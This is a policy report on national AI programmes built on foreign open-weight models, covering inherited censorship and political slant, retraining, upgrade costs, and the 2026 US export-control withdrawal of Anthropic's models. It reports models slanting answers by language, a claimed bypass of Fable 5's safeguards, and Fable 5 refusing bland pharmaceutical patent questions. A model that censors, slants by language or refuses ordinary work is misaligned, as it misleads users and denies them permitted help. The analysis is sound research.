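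CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions, each with one about China and one about a similar subject elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Pairing them separates censorship about China from a general reluctance to discuss painful subjects. Four AI models from different companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores closely matched those of human judges on a sample. In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla, reports a 45-point gap between the DeepSeek teacher's scores on the two halves of the core political pairs. Each student model stayed within 1 point of its own base.

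That base was GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. CTGT tuned this American model on a Chinese model's answers to finance problems, none of which concerned sensitive Chinese subjects. It didn't remove censorship from a Chinese model, despite what the headline implies. On political questions, the tuned model kept the American base's odds, as the formula would suggest. The experiment is good news for anyone who uses a Chinese teacher for a narrow task, and modest evidence that a fine-tuned model keeps its base's values.

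The result was not certain in advance. Earlier experiments on "subliminal learning" showed that a teacher model can pass on a trait, such as a liking for owls, to a student model through seemingly unrelated data, even strings of numbers. But this seems to require that both models have the same starting weights. CTGT plans to test a Chinese teacher with a Chinese base model such as Qwen, where transfer is more likely.

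A teacher model's values can pass easily to a student model if the training data include sensitive subjects. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model, describes training a Qwen assistant on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The resulting model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With only ten censored examples, the rate was still 82 per cent. Scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would not have noticed the censorship. Some of it also spread to other sensitive subjects.

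The outcome was very different for six small Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek itself distilled from R1, using about 800,000 examples. These models refused or gave a stock reply to at most 0.3 per cent of 10,030 questions that R1 had censored, probably because hardly any censored answers got into the training examples. This measure does not capture subtler slant.

The same distinction applies to the foreign models whose outputs were used to train the Swiss model Apertus 1.5. The Chinese models' mathematics solutions probably carry few political views. But an OpenAI model rewrote the answers to dangerous prompts, and those answers reflect judgements about what an assistant should refuse and how. Some of OpenAI's alignment choices have therefore probably passed into Apertus, even though Swiss developers trained it from scratch.

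### A pretrained model or a finished assistant?

Many open-weight developers publish both a pretrained model and the assistant they made from it. Starting from the assistant saves a national developer most of the post-training, but it also carries over more of the original company's decisions.

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the pretrained and assistant versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 84 unfinished sentences. The pretrained model often continued in a partisan voice. It completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, as if the foundation were writing, and in another it called a national health scheme a disaster. It completed other sentences with left-wing advocacy. The assistant described the foundation from outside, summarised the health scheme neutrally, and set out arguments for and against abortion access.

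Meta's post-training had not erased the partisan material. Tam had earlier found a direction in the assistant's internal numbers that separates Republican from Democratic text. In the new work, Tam found five features linked to political content that were sometimes active in the pretrained model but inactive in the assistant. When Tam artificially strengthened two of these features, the pretrained model's text became partisan and the assistant's stayed balanced. But pushing the assistant along the whole partisan direction could still make it produce partisan text. Further tuning by a national developer might therefore weaken Meta's neutral style and lead the model to produce some of the older partisan material, though Tam didn't test this and studied only one model.

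Meta chose neutrality, which is itself a value. In a country where almost everyone accepts public health care, an assistant that lists arguments for and against it reflects an American view of which questions are open to debate.

A developer who starts from the pretrained version can change some kinds of values more than others. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models answered 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion as they were trained further. Fine-tuning on example conversations changed the answers quickly. Training a small Llama on real conversations between users and an OpenAI model raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, almost all of it within the first tenth of the training. Training the same Llama on a different set of instructions instead left neutrality unchanged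 but raised support for immigration by 15 points.

The next stage, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, usually changed the model's positions less. In standard datasets, the two answers in a pair tend to express the same values, so training on them does little to favour one position over another. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs whose answers expressed different values, this stage could also change a model's positions.

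Two other studies emphasise pretraining. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined the published training data of the American model Olmo 3 and tested the model's views with 239 statements from European voting guides. On eight policy issues, the pretrained version already leaned the same way as the finished one, mostly to the left, and post-training made the lean stronger. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.7 to 1 in the pretraining data and by 4.5 or 6.3 to 1 in the post-training data. The models' positions correlated closely with the data, but the study covered only eight issues and did not test whether changing the data would change the positions. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that the base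 model and its pretraining data had a more lasting effect on trade-offs involving values such as politeness than the choice of feedback data or training method.

These findings can be reconciled. Example conversations often deal directly with immigration, so they can quickly set a model's position on it. They rarely require a model to weigh freedom against love, or tact against candour, so the pretrained model's leanings on those questions are more likely to last. A national developer that starts from a pretrained model can probably decide what its model says about the country's best-known controversies, but will have less control over the model's general outlook.

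Chinese censorship seems to belong largely to the first kind. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 assistants come from the same pretrained model, but V3 censored only 13 per cent of the 10,030 questions that R1 censored. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers had picked questions that R1 censored. Still, identical pretraining can't explain the difference, so DeepSeek's later training must have added a good deal of censorship. A developer that starts from a pretrained Chinese model, before any later training, would probably avoid much of it.

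A model can also pick up a government's views from its pretraining text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites work by Waight and colleagues, who found Chinese state media in widely used multilingual training data. When they continued to pretrain models on this material, the models became more favourable to the Chinese government.

Training from scratch doesn't guarantee local values either. Ceron and colleagues also tested Falcon 2, an Emirati national model pretrained on mostly English web pages. Its answers leaned in much the same direction as those of the American model Olmo 3. The Emirates own Falcon's weights, but a large part of the leaning in its answers seems to come from the English-language internet.

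### The language of the question

Chinese state media also affect American models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A model's answers in Chinese presumably draw more on Chinese text, much of which is subject to censorship. Amed and Knockel (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM*, warn that models trained on censored text are more likely to agree with the state.

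Comparisons between Chinese and American models also change with the language. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) counts slanted answers rather than refusals. In Chinese, R1 gave about one and a half times as many slanted answers as OpenAI's o3-mini-high, but in English the difference disappeared. Of the questions that R1 always censored in English, with a refusal or a stock reply, it censored nearly all in Chinese, but 81 per cent in Korean and 61 per cent in Farsi.

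The effect isn't limited to China. According to *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), models gave their most left-libertarian answers in English and more centrist or right-leaning ones in languages such as Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian. A government therefore can't assume that a test in English or Chinese shows how a model will answer citizens in their own languages. The China Media Project tested Uganda's model in Luganda, and the model needs testing in the country's other languages too.

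### How much inherited values matter

An average political score can make a model look more moderate than it is. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters. Many models looked moderate overall only because strongly left-wing positions on some subjects cancelled out strongly right-wing ones on others. A ministry that checks a base model should therefore check each subject it cares about separately.

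Aldahoul and colleagues also measured whether models change people's minds. American voters who discussed a policy with a model moved towards the model's position by 3.5 percentage points on average. But the whole effect came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. Without such instructions, the models didn't measurably change voters' views. A single conversation can't show what years of use at school would do. Still, the finding suggests a slight inherited slant is less dangerous than deliberate instructions, which a country's own government can give as easily as a foreign company.

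Once a country has downloaded a model's weights, neither Alibaba nor Meta can change how that model answers questions about Taiwan or abortion. A fine-tuned open-weight model therefore leaves the country less exposed to a foreign developer than a closed model does, even if it keeps all of the base model's values.

Fine-tuning a foreign model usually leaves a country with no more of that model's values than using the foreign assistant unchanged would. A national programme can still increase the model's influence if it puts that one model into every school and office where people would otherwise have used several with different slants, or if a national label leads people to trust the answers more. Users could judge this influence better if more developers said which model they started from and whether it was the pretrained version or the finished assistant.

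## Can a country replace inherited values, or does each upgrade bring them back?

A government that dislikes the answers its model inherited can train the model further. This works, at least in part, on the subjects the new training covers. But the changes exist only in that model's weights, so a country that moves to a newer base model has to make them again.

### What replacement takes

Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so it can't be taken off like a filter over a neutral model. A national developer therefore can't delete Alibaba's or Meta's choices, and can only train different behaviour over them and then check what else has changed.

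The work has five steps:

1. **Find the inherited behaviour.** Refusals are easy to count, but omissions are not. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at 99 subjects that Chinese censors often target. On nearly all of them, DeepSeek's R1 used more of the sensitive terms while reasoning than in its final answer. (Reasoning also tends to be longer, which may explain part of the gap.)
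2. **Decide what the model should say instead.** This is fairly easy for the events of 1989 in Beijing and much harder for the country's own border disputes.
3. **Make training data.** People who know both the subject and the local language have to write or check the answers. Translating English answers is cheaper but brings in English-language assumptions.
4. **Retrain the model**, with enough ordinary tasks in the mix that it doesn't lose other skills.
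5. **Test the version that citizens will use**, in every language they will use.

Suppose a country asks a model about 300 sensitive subjects in 11 languages, three times each. Reading the 9,900 answers at two minutes each would take 330 hours, or about two months of one person's work, which any government can afford. Finding people who know what to look for is harder. Colville, Yang and colleagues point out in *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report, that most developers lack the knowledge of China needed to clean up a Chinese model.

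### Perplexity's attempt on DeepSeek R1

The best-known attempt came from Perplexity, an American search company, which retrained R1 in early 2025 and called the result R1 1776. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 user prompts about them in several languages. If each training example were 2,000 tokens long, the set would total 80 million tokens, which is tiny for AI training. Most of the effort must have gone into choosing the questions and getting the answers right.

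Perplexity tested *R1 1776* on more than 1,000 examples, according to the model's page. Human annotators and AI judges looked for evasive or sanitised answers. Perplexity concluded that it had removed the censorship from R1 and kept its reasoning ability.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found a gap in that testing. At full precision, the version with 70 billion weights answered questions on all ten groups of subjects compared, but it refused all ten after compression to 8 bits per weight, which makes a model cheaper to run. Perplexity had tested the uncompressed model but was serving customers the compressed one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. One likely explanation is that retraining moved many weights only slightly and the rounding undid some of those small moves.

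The China Media Project's digest, Lingua Sinica, raised a different objection, reporting that even "uncensored" versions of R1 still produced the claim that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times. This is compatible with Perplexity's finding, since Perplexity mainly measured whether the model avoided questions.

Researchers disagree on how often these models refuse. *R1dacted* found almost no refusals in the version of R1 that DeepSeek distilled into Llama, but Rager and colleagues found that the same model refused a wide range of politically sensitive requests. The two teams used different questions and settings, so a government that relies on a single test could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

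### Companies that built on Chinese models

Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some of them Chinese and some building on Chinese models. They found Chinese official messaging in the models of all ten.

Researchers tested a model from Abeja, a Japanese company that built on Qwen2.5 and has received 100 million yen (about $650,000) from Japan's economy ministry to develop models. They asked about islands that Japan administers and China claims. When they used only the Japanese name, the model's answer described the islands as under Japanese control. When they added the Chinese name, its answer described them as Chinese territory since ancient times.

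Another was NurAI, a Malaysian assistant for Muslim users, built on DeepSeek's V3. It gave a balanced answer to an English question about the history of Taiwan as "its own country", but gave Beijing's position when the researchers misspelled "its" as "it's". New training can evidently cover the expected wording of a question and miss a slight variation.

These tests show that developers can easily leave some propaganda in a model. Colville and colleagues say the cost and time of retraining discourage thorough work. The tests were small and qualitative, with three attempts per question, and the researchers were looking for propaganda, so the results don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

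### SEA-LION's four bases

AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, makes the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. It has built variants on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and the Swiss model Apertus, according to GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*. A programme of this size probably couldn't have changed base models so often if doing so were very expensive.

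The amount of further training has fallen with each of these versions:

| Version | Base | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 | 200 billion tokens of English, computer code and regional languages, then example conversations |
| 4 (Qwen variant) | Qwen3-32B | Over 100 billion tokens of regional languages |
| 4.5 (Qwen variant) | Qwen3.6-27B | Distillation from a larger Qwen, then merging of models |

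The figures for version 3 come from the developers' paper, *SEA-LION*, and those for version 4 from Alibaba Cloud, which helped with the training. AI Singapore built version 4 models on both Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma 3. The Gemma model ranked first for Tamil and Filipino, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) presents version 4 as a switch of supplier, but AI Singapore was keeping several suppliers, which is safer than moving from one to another.

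The computing for further training costs very little. At six calculations per weight per token, training Qwen3-32B on 100 billion more tokens takes about 1.9 × 10²² calculations. A chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would need about 13,000 hours, which would cost about $27,000 at $2 an hour. Ten trial runs of the same size would add $270,000. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a fine-tuned national model at single-digit millions of dollars, so most of the money presumably goes on people, data and testing.

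Each family of models has its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, and a poor one breaks words in Thai or Tamil into many small pieces. William Tjhi of AI Singapore preferred Gemma's tokenizer for Southeast Asian languages, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*. A programme that changes its base model has to check the tokenizer again, along with licences, software and every application that staff have built on the old model.

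Switching to a new base model takes relatively little work, largely because the national developer leaves most of the new base as it is. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, and the 100 billion that Singapore added came to less than 0.3 per cent of that. For version 4.5, both the base and the teacher were Qwen models. AI Singapore's model page, *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT*, lists tests of translation, reasoning, cultural knowledge and conversation, but none of contested political questions. An open-weight OpenAI model judges the conversation test, which seems reasonable for assessing how well a model follows instructions. But a programme that used the same judge to check its model's values would partly be measuring agreement with OpenAI.

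Colville and colleagues also tested a model backed by the Singaporean government and built with Qwen3. It repeated Chinese propaganda in some languages but not others. They don't name the model, but their description fits the Qwen variant of SEA-LION version 4.

### The upgrade cycle

A new base model brings whatever values its developer put into that version, which may differ from those in the last one. Colville and colleagues found that a small Qwen2.5 model would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, while a newer and larger Qwen3 model refused questions that the older one had answered. A country that checked Qwen2.5, found little to correct and then upgraded to Qwen3 would have imported more censorship, though the next version could bring less.

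Skipping upgrades also leaves a national model further behind the frontier. Suppose the best open-weight model is four months behind the frontier when it comes out, and the national developer starts work on it immediately. The national model's lag then depends on how long the work takes and how often the developer repeats it with a newer model.

| Time to adapt a base | New version every | Lag at launch | Lag just before replacement | Average lag |
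|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 10 months | 22 months | 16 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 10 months | 16 months | 13 months |
| 2 months | 12 months | 6 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| 2 months | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 9 months |

If each version takes six months of work, upgrading twice a year instead of once makes the model in use three months newer on average. At $5 million a version, that costs another $5 million a year. Cutting the work to two months makes the model four months newer and may even save money, so a programme under pressure will be tempted to do that first. The search for inherited values is easy to cut because nobody notices at launch that it was skipped.

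A programme can reduce this pressure by investing in things it can reuse when the base model changes, such as test questions, training data in local languages, and staff who know how to use both. Changes to the old model's weights generally don't carry over. The second replacement should therefore cost much less than the first, provided the programme has kept its materials.

A country can also let its model look things up, and can keep doing so after an upgrade. Colville and colleagues compared two versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The downloadable version, without internet access, followed the Chinese government's line on religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy. The version on Moonshot's own site, which could search the web, gave balanced answers on both topics. Moonshot had trained the two versions differently, so search may not be the whole explanation. When asked about Uyghur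 culture, the online version also kept recommending one study tour of Xinjiang by Chinese universities. A library of checked documents would probably help a national assistant with facts, but the model would still determine what information from the library gets used.

For stable tasks like translation, a country can keep the old model for years and avoid most of this work.

### K2 Think leaves Qwen

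The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi has tried to keep upgrades from bringing back inherited values by training its own base model. Its reasoning model K2 Think, released in September 2025, was a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. In December the university published K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch. In January 2026, four months after K2 Think's first release, it rebuilt K2 Think on K2-V2 instead of Qwen.

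MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) calls the new version "100% sovereign" and says that it uses only data curated by the university's own institute. The institute did not create all of that data, which includes science questions from a collection that Nvidia had published for its Nemotron models. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the base model was also pretrained on about 950 billion words of questions and answers, which a small model from the French company Mistral generated using documents that the team had collected.

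The next generation, from November 2026, relies far more on such text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models, four of which share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. About 10 trillion of these are synthetic, meaning that software wrote them, usually another AI model. For the mathematics, Alibaba's Qwen3 generated solutions worth 800 billion tokens, and an open-weight OpenAI model generated another 424 billion. The OpenAI model then turned Qwen's solutions into study guides (566 billion tokens) and dialogues (1.5 trillion). These four sets total about 3.3 trillion tokens. Although the university had stopped using Qwen as a base, Qwen was now one of the main sources of its training text.

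Foreign values are more likely to return through the dialogues than through the solutions to equations. The solutions probably contain few opinions on political subjects such as Taiwan, whereas the debates, interviews and lessons show a model how to disagree, correct someone or admit a mistake. Earlier research found that pretraining data have a lasting effect on how models make trade-offs, such as between politeness and honesty. Nobody seems to have measured this for K2-Horizon.

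The team didn't check most of the synthetic text for errors. *K2-Horizon* argues that a wrong answer at the end of a long solution adds only a little noise to thousands of useful tokens. That argument is good for random mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but weaker for a value that slants every document the same way, because more text would reinforce it.

Training from scratch still has two clear advantages. First, the university has published its pretraining data, the software used to produce that data and 380 intermediate versions of the models, so anyone who finds an unwanted tendency can look for its source and retrain without it. Nobody outside Alibaba can do this for Qwen. Second, a country no longer has to accept a poor model when it gives up a foreign base. The largest K2-Horizon model came first or second among five open models on most coding and agent tests, though it was weaker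 in expert-level science and the comparison left out Kimi K3.

Training that largest model on its 17 trillion tokens took about 2.4 × 10²⁴ calculations, counting only the weights active for each token. That is roughly 125 times the computing used for the Qwen variant of SEA-LION version 4, not including experiments and data generation.

### The safety work that comes with it

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new data are harmless, because it changes the weights that the safeguards depend on. A national developer therefore has to retest the safeguards after every round of training and repair any that have weakened. According to its page, SEA-LION version 4.5 "has not been aligned for safety", and that work is left to its users. A large bank can probably do it, but a town council that downloads a government-branded model may assume that someone already has.

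A developer that trains a model from scratch inherits no safeguards and must create all of them. MBZUAI reports that the new K2 Think responded safely in more than 97 per cent of its tests on violence and crime, misinformation, and discrimination. In tests on privacy, personal data and physical safety, the rate was 83 per cent, and the university itself rates the remaining risk as critical. The model also refused 89.5 per cent of requests to write code for cyber attacks, a large improvement on its predecessor. These results give an idea of how much work a country takes on when it stops relying on a foreign company's post-training.

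### Will there be new bases to download?

The upgrade cycle depends on someone continuing to publish strong models. American companies such as Meta pioneered open-weight models, but Chinese companies now lead, and Qwen overtook Llama in total downloads in about September 2025. A programme that had tied its tools and data to Llama would have had to switch to another model family or fall behind.

Licences can also change. Moonshot's condition for Kimi K3 applies to businesses that earn more than $20 million a year from hosting models. It presumably wouldn't apply to a ministry that runs Kimi K3 for its own staff, but it might apply to a national cloud company. If 20 ministries each paid such a company $1.2 million a year for hosting, it would earn $24 million and need Moonshot's agreement before it could offer them the model.

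The American government may limit the supply too. In July 2026, after reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, two groups of companies objected within two days of each other, in letters that Woodward and Rogoyski describe. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked the government to distinguish between a service that a foreign adversary controls and public weights that an American company runs itself. The second group, which included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, argued that defenders against cyber attacks need open models as good as those the attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't sign the second letter as first published and were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

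American restrictions would affect other countries mainly through American companies, which run many of the clouds and websites that supply Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and enough machines to run them. For Kimi K3, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, four times the minimum needed to run one copy. Stored copies don't help with the next upgrade, though. If Chinese models became unavailable, or too politically awkward to use, a country without its own base model would have to choose mainly among American models, and so among American companies' values.

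Open models from Switzerland and Abu Dhabi give countries slightly more choice. AI Singapore has already used Switzerland's Apertus as a base, and the licence for Abu Dhabi's K2-Horizon lets others do the same with its models. A country could start from an earlier version of K2-Horizon, before most of the post-training. It would still depend on a foreign developer for the next generation of models, but it could inspect what it was inheriting.

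### Who should choose a national model's values?

Supporters of national models have a reasonable complaint. Tjhi told Google that the world's leading models reflect the worldviews of the American West Coast and China. Singapore's digital minister has said that models trained mainly on English text may not suit Singapore or its neighbours. In a democracy, citizens can vote out a government that makes bad choices about a model, but they have no such power over Alibaba or Meta.

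But a government is a poor judge of questions about itself. Colville and colleagues found that a model that a university in the Emirates built on Qwen2.5 gave different answers in English and Arabic about abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen. The English answer gave the facts, while the Arabic answer called the same information unreliable and stressed the government's denial. The description fits the first version of K2 Think. Models that Indian companies built on DeepSeek in early 2025 refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. Uganda's Sunflower model defended the high salaries of the country's members of parliament.

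None of this proves that a minister ordered the answers. A company that wants government contracts may be cautious without being told, and local training text may already favour the government. The effect on users is similar whatever the cause. A country that censors its own model still counts as less dependent than one that uses a foreign lab's service, because the three tests of dependence measure exposure to suppliers, not whether citizens get honest answers.

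"National values" are also hard to define. When the researchers asked NurAI in English about Malaysia's and Indonesia's stance on gay rights, it emphasised how much gay people suffer. In Malay and Indonesian, it urged gay people to reform and turn to God. Its answer about who owns a disputed area of land changed with the language too. SEA-LION serves speakers of Burmese, Thai, Vietnamese and several other languages, but Singapore funds it, and Singapore's government has no mandate to decide what Burmese users should hear.

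The China Media Project worries that such models will divide the world into local versions of the truth. The argument is strong for facts, because whether guards tortured prisoners doesn't depend on the language of the question. It is weaker for religion or family life, where a model from California isn't neutral either. On those subjects, a national model could reasonably reflect local custom and describe the disagreement, as long as it doesn't tell users there is none.

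Governments could make their influence easier to see by publishing the subjects on which they retrained a model and the instructions they gave the people who wrote the answers. An independent body, such as a university or a public broadcaster with secure funding, could choose the test questions. Paired questions, like those CTGT used for China, could show whether the model's answers are franker about a neighbour's prisons than about the country's own. Publishing the weights would let journalists and foreign researchers run the same tests on each new version.

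## Does a national programme help when foreign access is cut off?

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement applied anywhere in the world and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mythos is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, so Anthropic had at first offered it only to selected companies and agencies, which used it to repair their own systems. Fable 5 was open to the public and had stronger safeguards.

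Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came just before 10 p.m. Washington time, less than five hours after the letter. The next attempt returned an error recommending Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), all its other models stayed available.

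On 26 June the department let a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The department then withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after it had become unavailable. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic was still working with the government to offer Mythos to partners abroad.

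Fable 5 returned with tighter safeguards, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A lawyer at Steptoe had already seen it balk at bland patent questions because the patents covered pharmaceuticals, and found it "even touchier" after its return. A ministry that had tested the model in early June would have needed to retest it in July.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which it sends to notify one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department often uses such letters to stop chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

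The letter cited two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. One is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm knows of no earlier case in which the Commerce Department applied this rule to every foreign person in every country.

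Using a model over the internet also probably does not count as an export, because the user receives answers but never the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it.

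The government could reply that users can distil a model from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to a similar case in the rules for ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but giving a foreigner in the United States the running version doesn't count as an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the government's authority plausible, though clearest for the weights. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. The department dropped the controls about a week later, which may leave the question open.

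The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards with a method that could turn the model into a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

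The head of the export-control bureau told Congress in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global (2026) reports. One department can therefore make the same decision again within an afternoon.

### The reaction abroad

G7 leaders met at Evian, France, three days after the withdrawal. President Macron accepted that the Americans had reason to fear attacks but called their response "in some regards strictly nationalist", according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI*. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. Macron expected progress within weeks, according to Reuters' *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). A diplomatic source quoted by The Jerusalem Post said the partners could be countries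 or companies. Nine days after the summit, the first exemptions went to American organisations.

Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expected much of the world to turn towards Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* gives earlier examples of strict American controls that sent buyers elsewhere, including controls on night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption.

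In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues that Europeans should not treat the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. That seems right, since Americans also lost access to the models and Washington asked Europe for nothing in return. But a supplier's motive affects only how likely another cut-off is, and a hospital that loses access is harmed just as much whatever the motive.

It is hard to judge from outside how likely another restriction is. On the day of the partial exemptions, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved, with no public list and no way to apply. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the government reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for such releases in August but didn't publish it. A foreign ministry therefore can't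 look up what would trigger another restriction.

### What each kind of programme would have preserved

The table compares the June withdrawal with a much harsher case, in which a country loses access to all American closed models and all new chips for a year or more. The entries are judgements.

| Programme | Kept in June 2026 | Kept in a long cut-off that includes chips |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained from scratch (Apertus) | Everything that ran on it | The same services, and the ability to train a successor on existing chips |
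| Fine-tuned foreign model (TAIDE) | Everything that ran on it | The same services, with a newer base only if someone still publishes one |
| Domestic compute (Abu Dhabi's cloud) | A place to run an open-weight model, if one was ready | Chips that nobody can now buy, unless a foreign operator has to leave |
| Localised closed model (Estonia's ChatGPT) | The service, because the order named Anthropic and not OpenAI | Only the country's own data and teaching materials |

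In June, national programmes would have made little difference to Fable 5 users. Their easiest replacement was Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both still on sale and far ahead of any national model. They still lost some capability, as Kan and colleagues count the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 as a step change. But the services that a national model kept running had mostly never used Fable. Keeping them running counts as a benefit of the programme only where a ministry would otherwise have put the service on Fable.

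Domestic servers didn't help either if they only gave access to a foreign company's closed model. Customers who used Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the order applied to Anthropic regardless of who owned the servers.

Public computers provide a fallback only if a replacement model is ready to use on them. Britain's public computing capacity had grown about tenfold within a year, and its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws roughly 5 megawatts, more than twice as much as the chips that trained Motif 3. British users still lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June. A British department could have switched to an open-weight model on public machines only if someone had already installed one, tested it on the department's work and reserved the capacity.

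### Why readiness mattered more than quality

Suppose a service is worth 100 a day with the best foreign model, 60 with a fallback model and nothing without any model. If foreign access is cut off, the loss is 100 a day until the fallback is running and 40 a day after that. The next table shows total losses.

| Fallback | 19-day cut-off | One-year cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,900 | 36,500 |
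| Worth 60, ready after 14 days | 1,600 | 15,440 |
| Worth 60, ready after 1 day | 820 | 14,660 |
| Worth 80, ready after 14 days | 1,500 | 8,420 |

Getting the weaker fallback ready 13 days sooner saves 780 whether the cut-off is short or long. Raising its quality from 60 to 80 saves only 100 in the short cut-off but 7,020 in the long one. For a withdrawal like June's, a government should therefore spend first on installing and testing a fallback. A better national model becomes much more valuable if the cut-off lasts for months.

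The justice ministry in the earlier example needed six months to replace its closed model, so in June it would have regained access to the original before a replacement was ready.

### A long cut-off that includes chips

A chip embargo would slow a national developer only modestly, because most of its yearly progress comes from better methods, which don't require new hardware. On the middle and lower estimates of technical progress, a from-scratch programme with a constant budget falls four to five and a half months further behind the frontier each year. If the country can buy no new chips and 5 per cent of its old ones fail annually, the programme falls five to seven and a half months further behind each year.

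That calculation assumes that the developers can still learn methods from abroad and that their share of the chips stays the same. The second assumption is doubtful. If foreign services were cut off, hospitals and tax offices would need the same chips to run models, and a government would probably give those uses priority over a training run.

Allas describes a similar dependence in Britain's F-35 fighter jets. The United States could slowly make the fleet less capable by withholding spare parts and software updates, though it has no switch that turns the jets off. A national data centre full of Nvidia chips is in much the same position if a domestic company runs it.

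### Bargaining with a fallback

A fallback could also save money while access continues. Suppose a year's access to a frontier model is worth 100 to a country and costs the lab nothing to supply, and that the two sides split the gains from a deal equally. A country with no fallback gains 100 from a deal, so it pays 50. If it has a fallback worth 60, the deal adds only 40, and it pays 20. In general, for access worth V and a fallback worth F,

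price = (V − F) / 2

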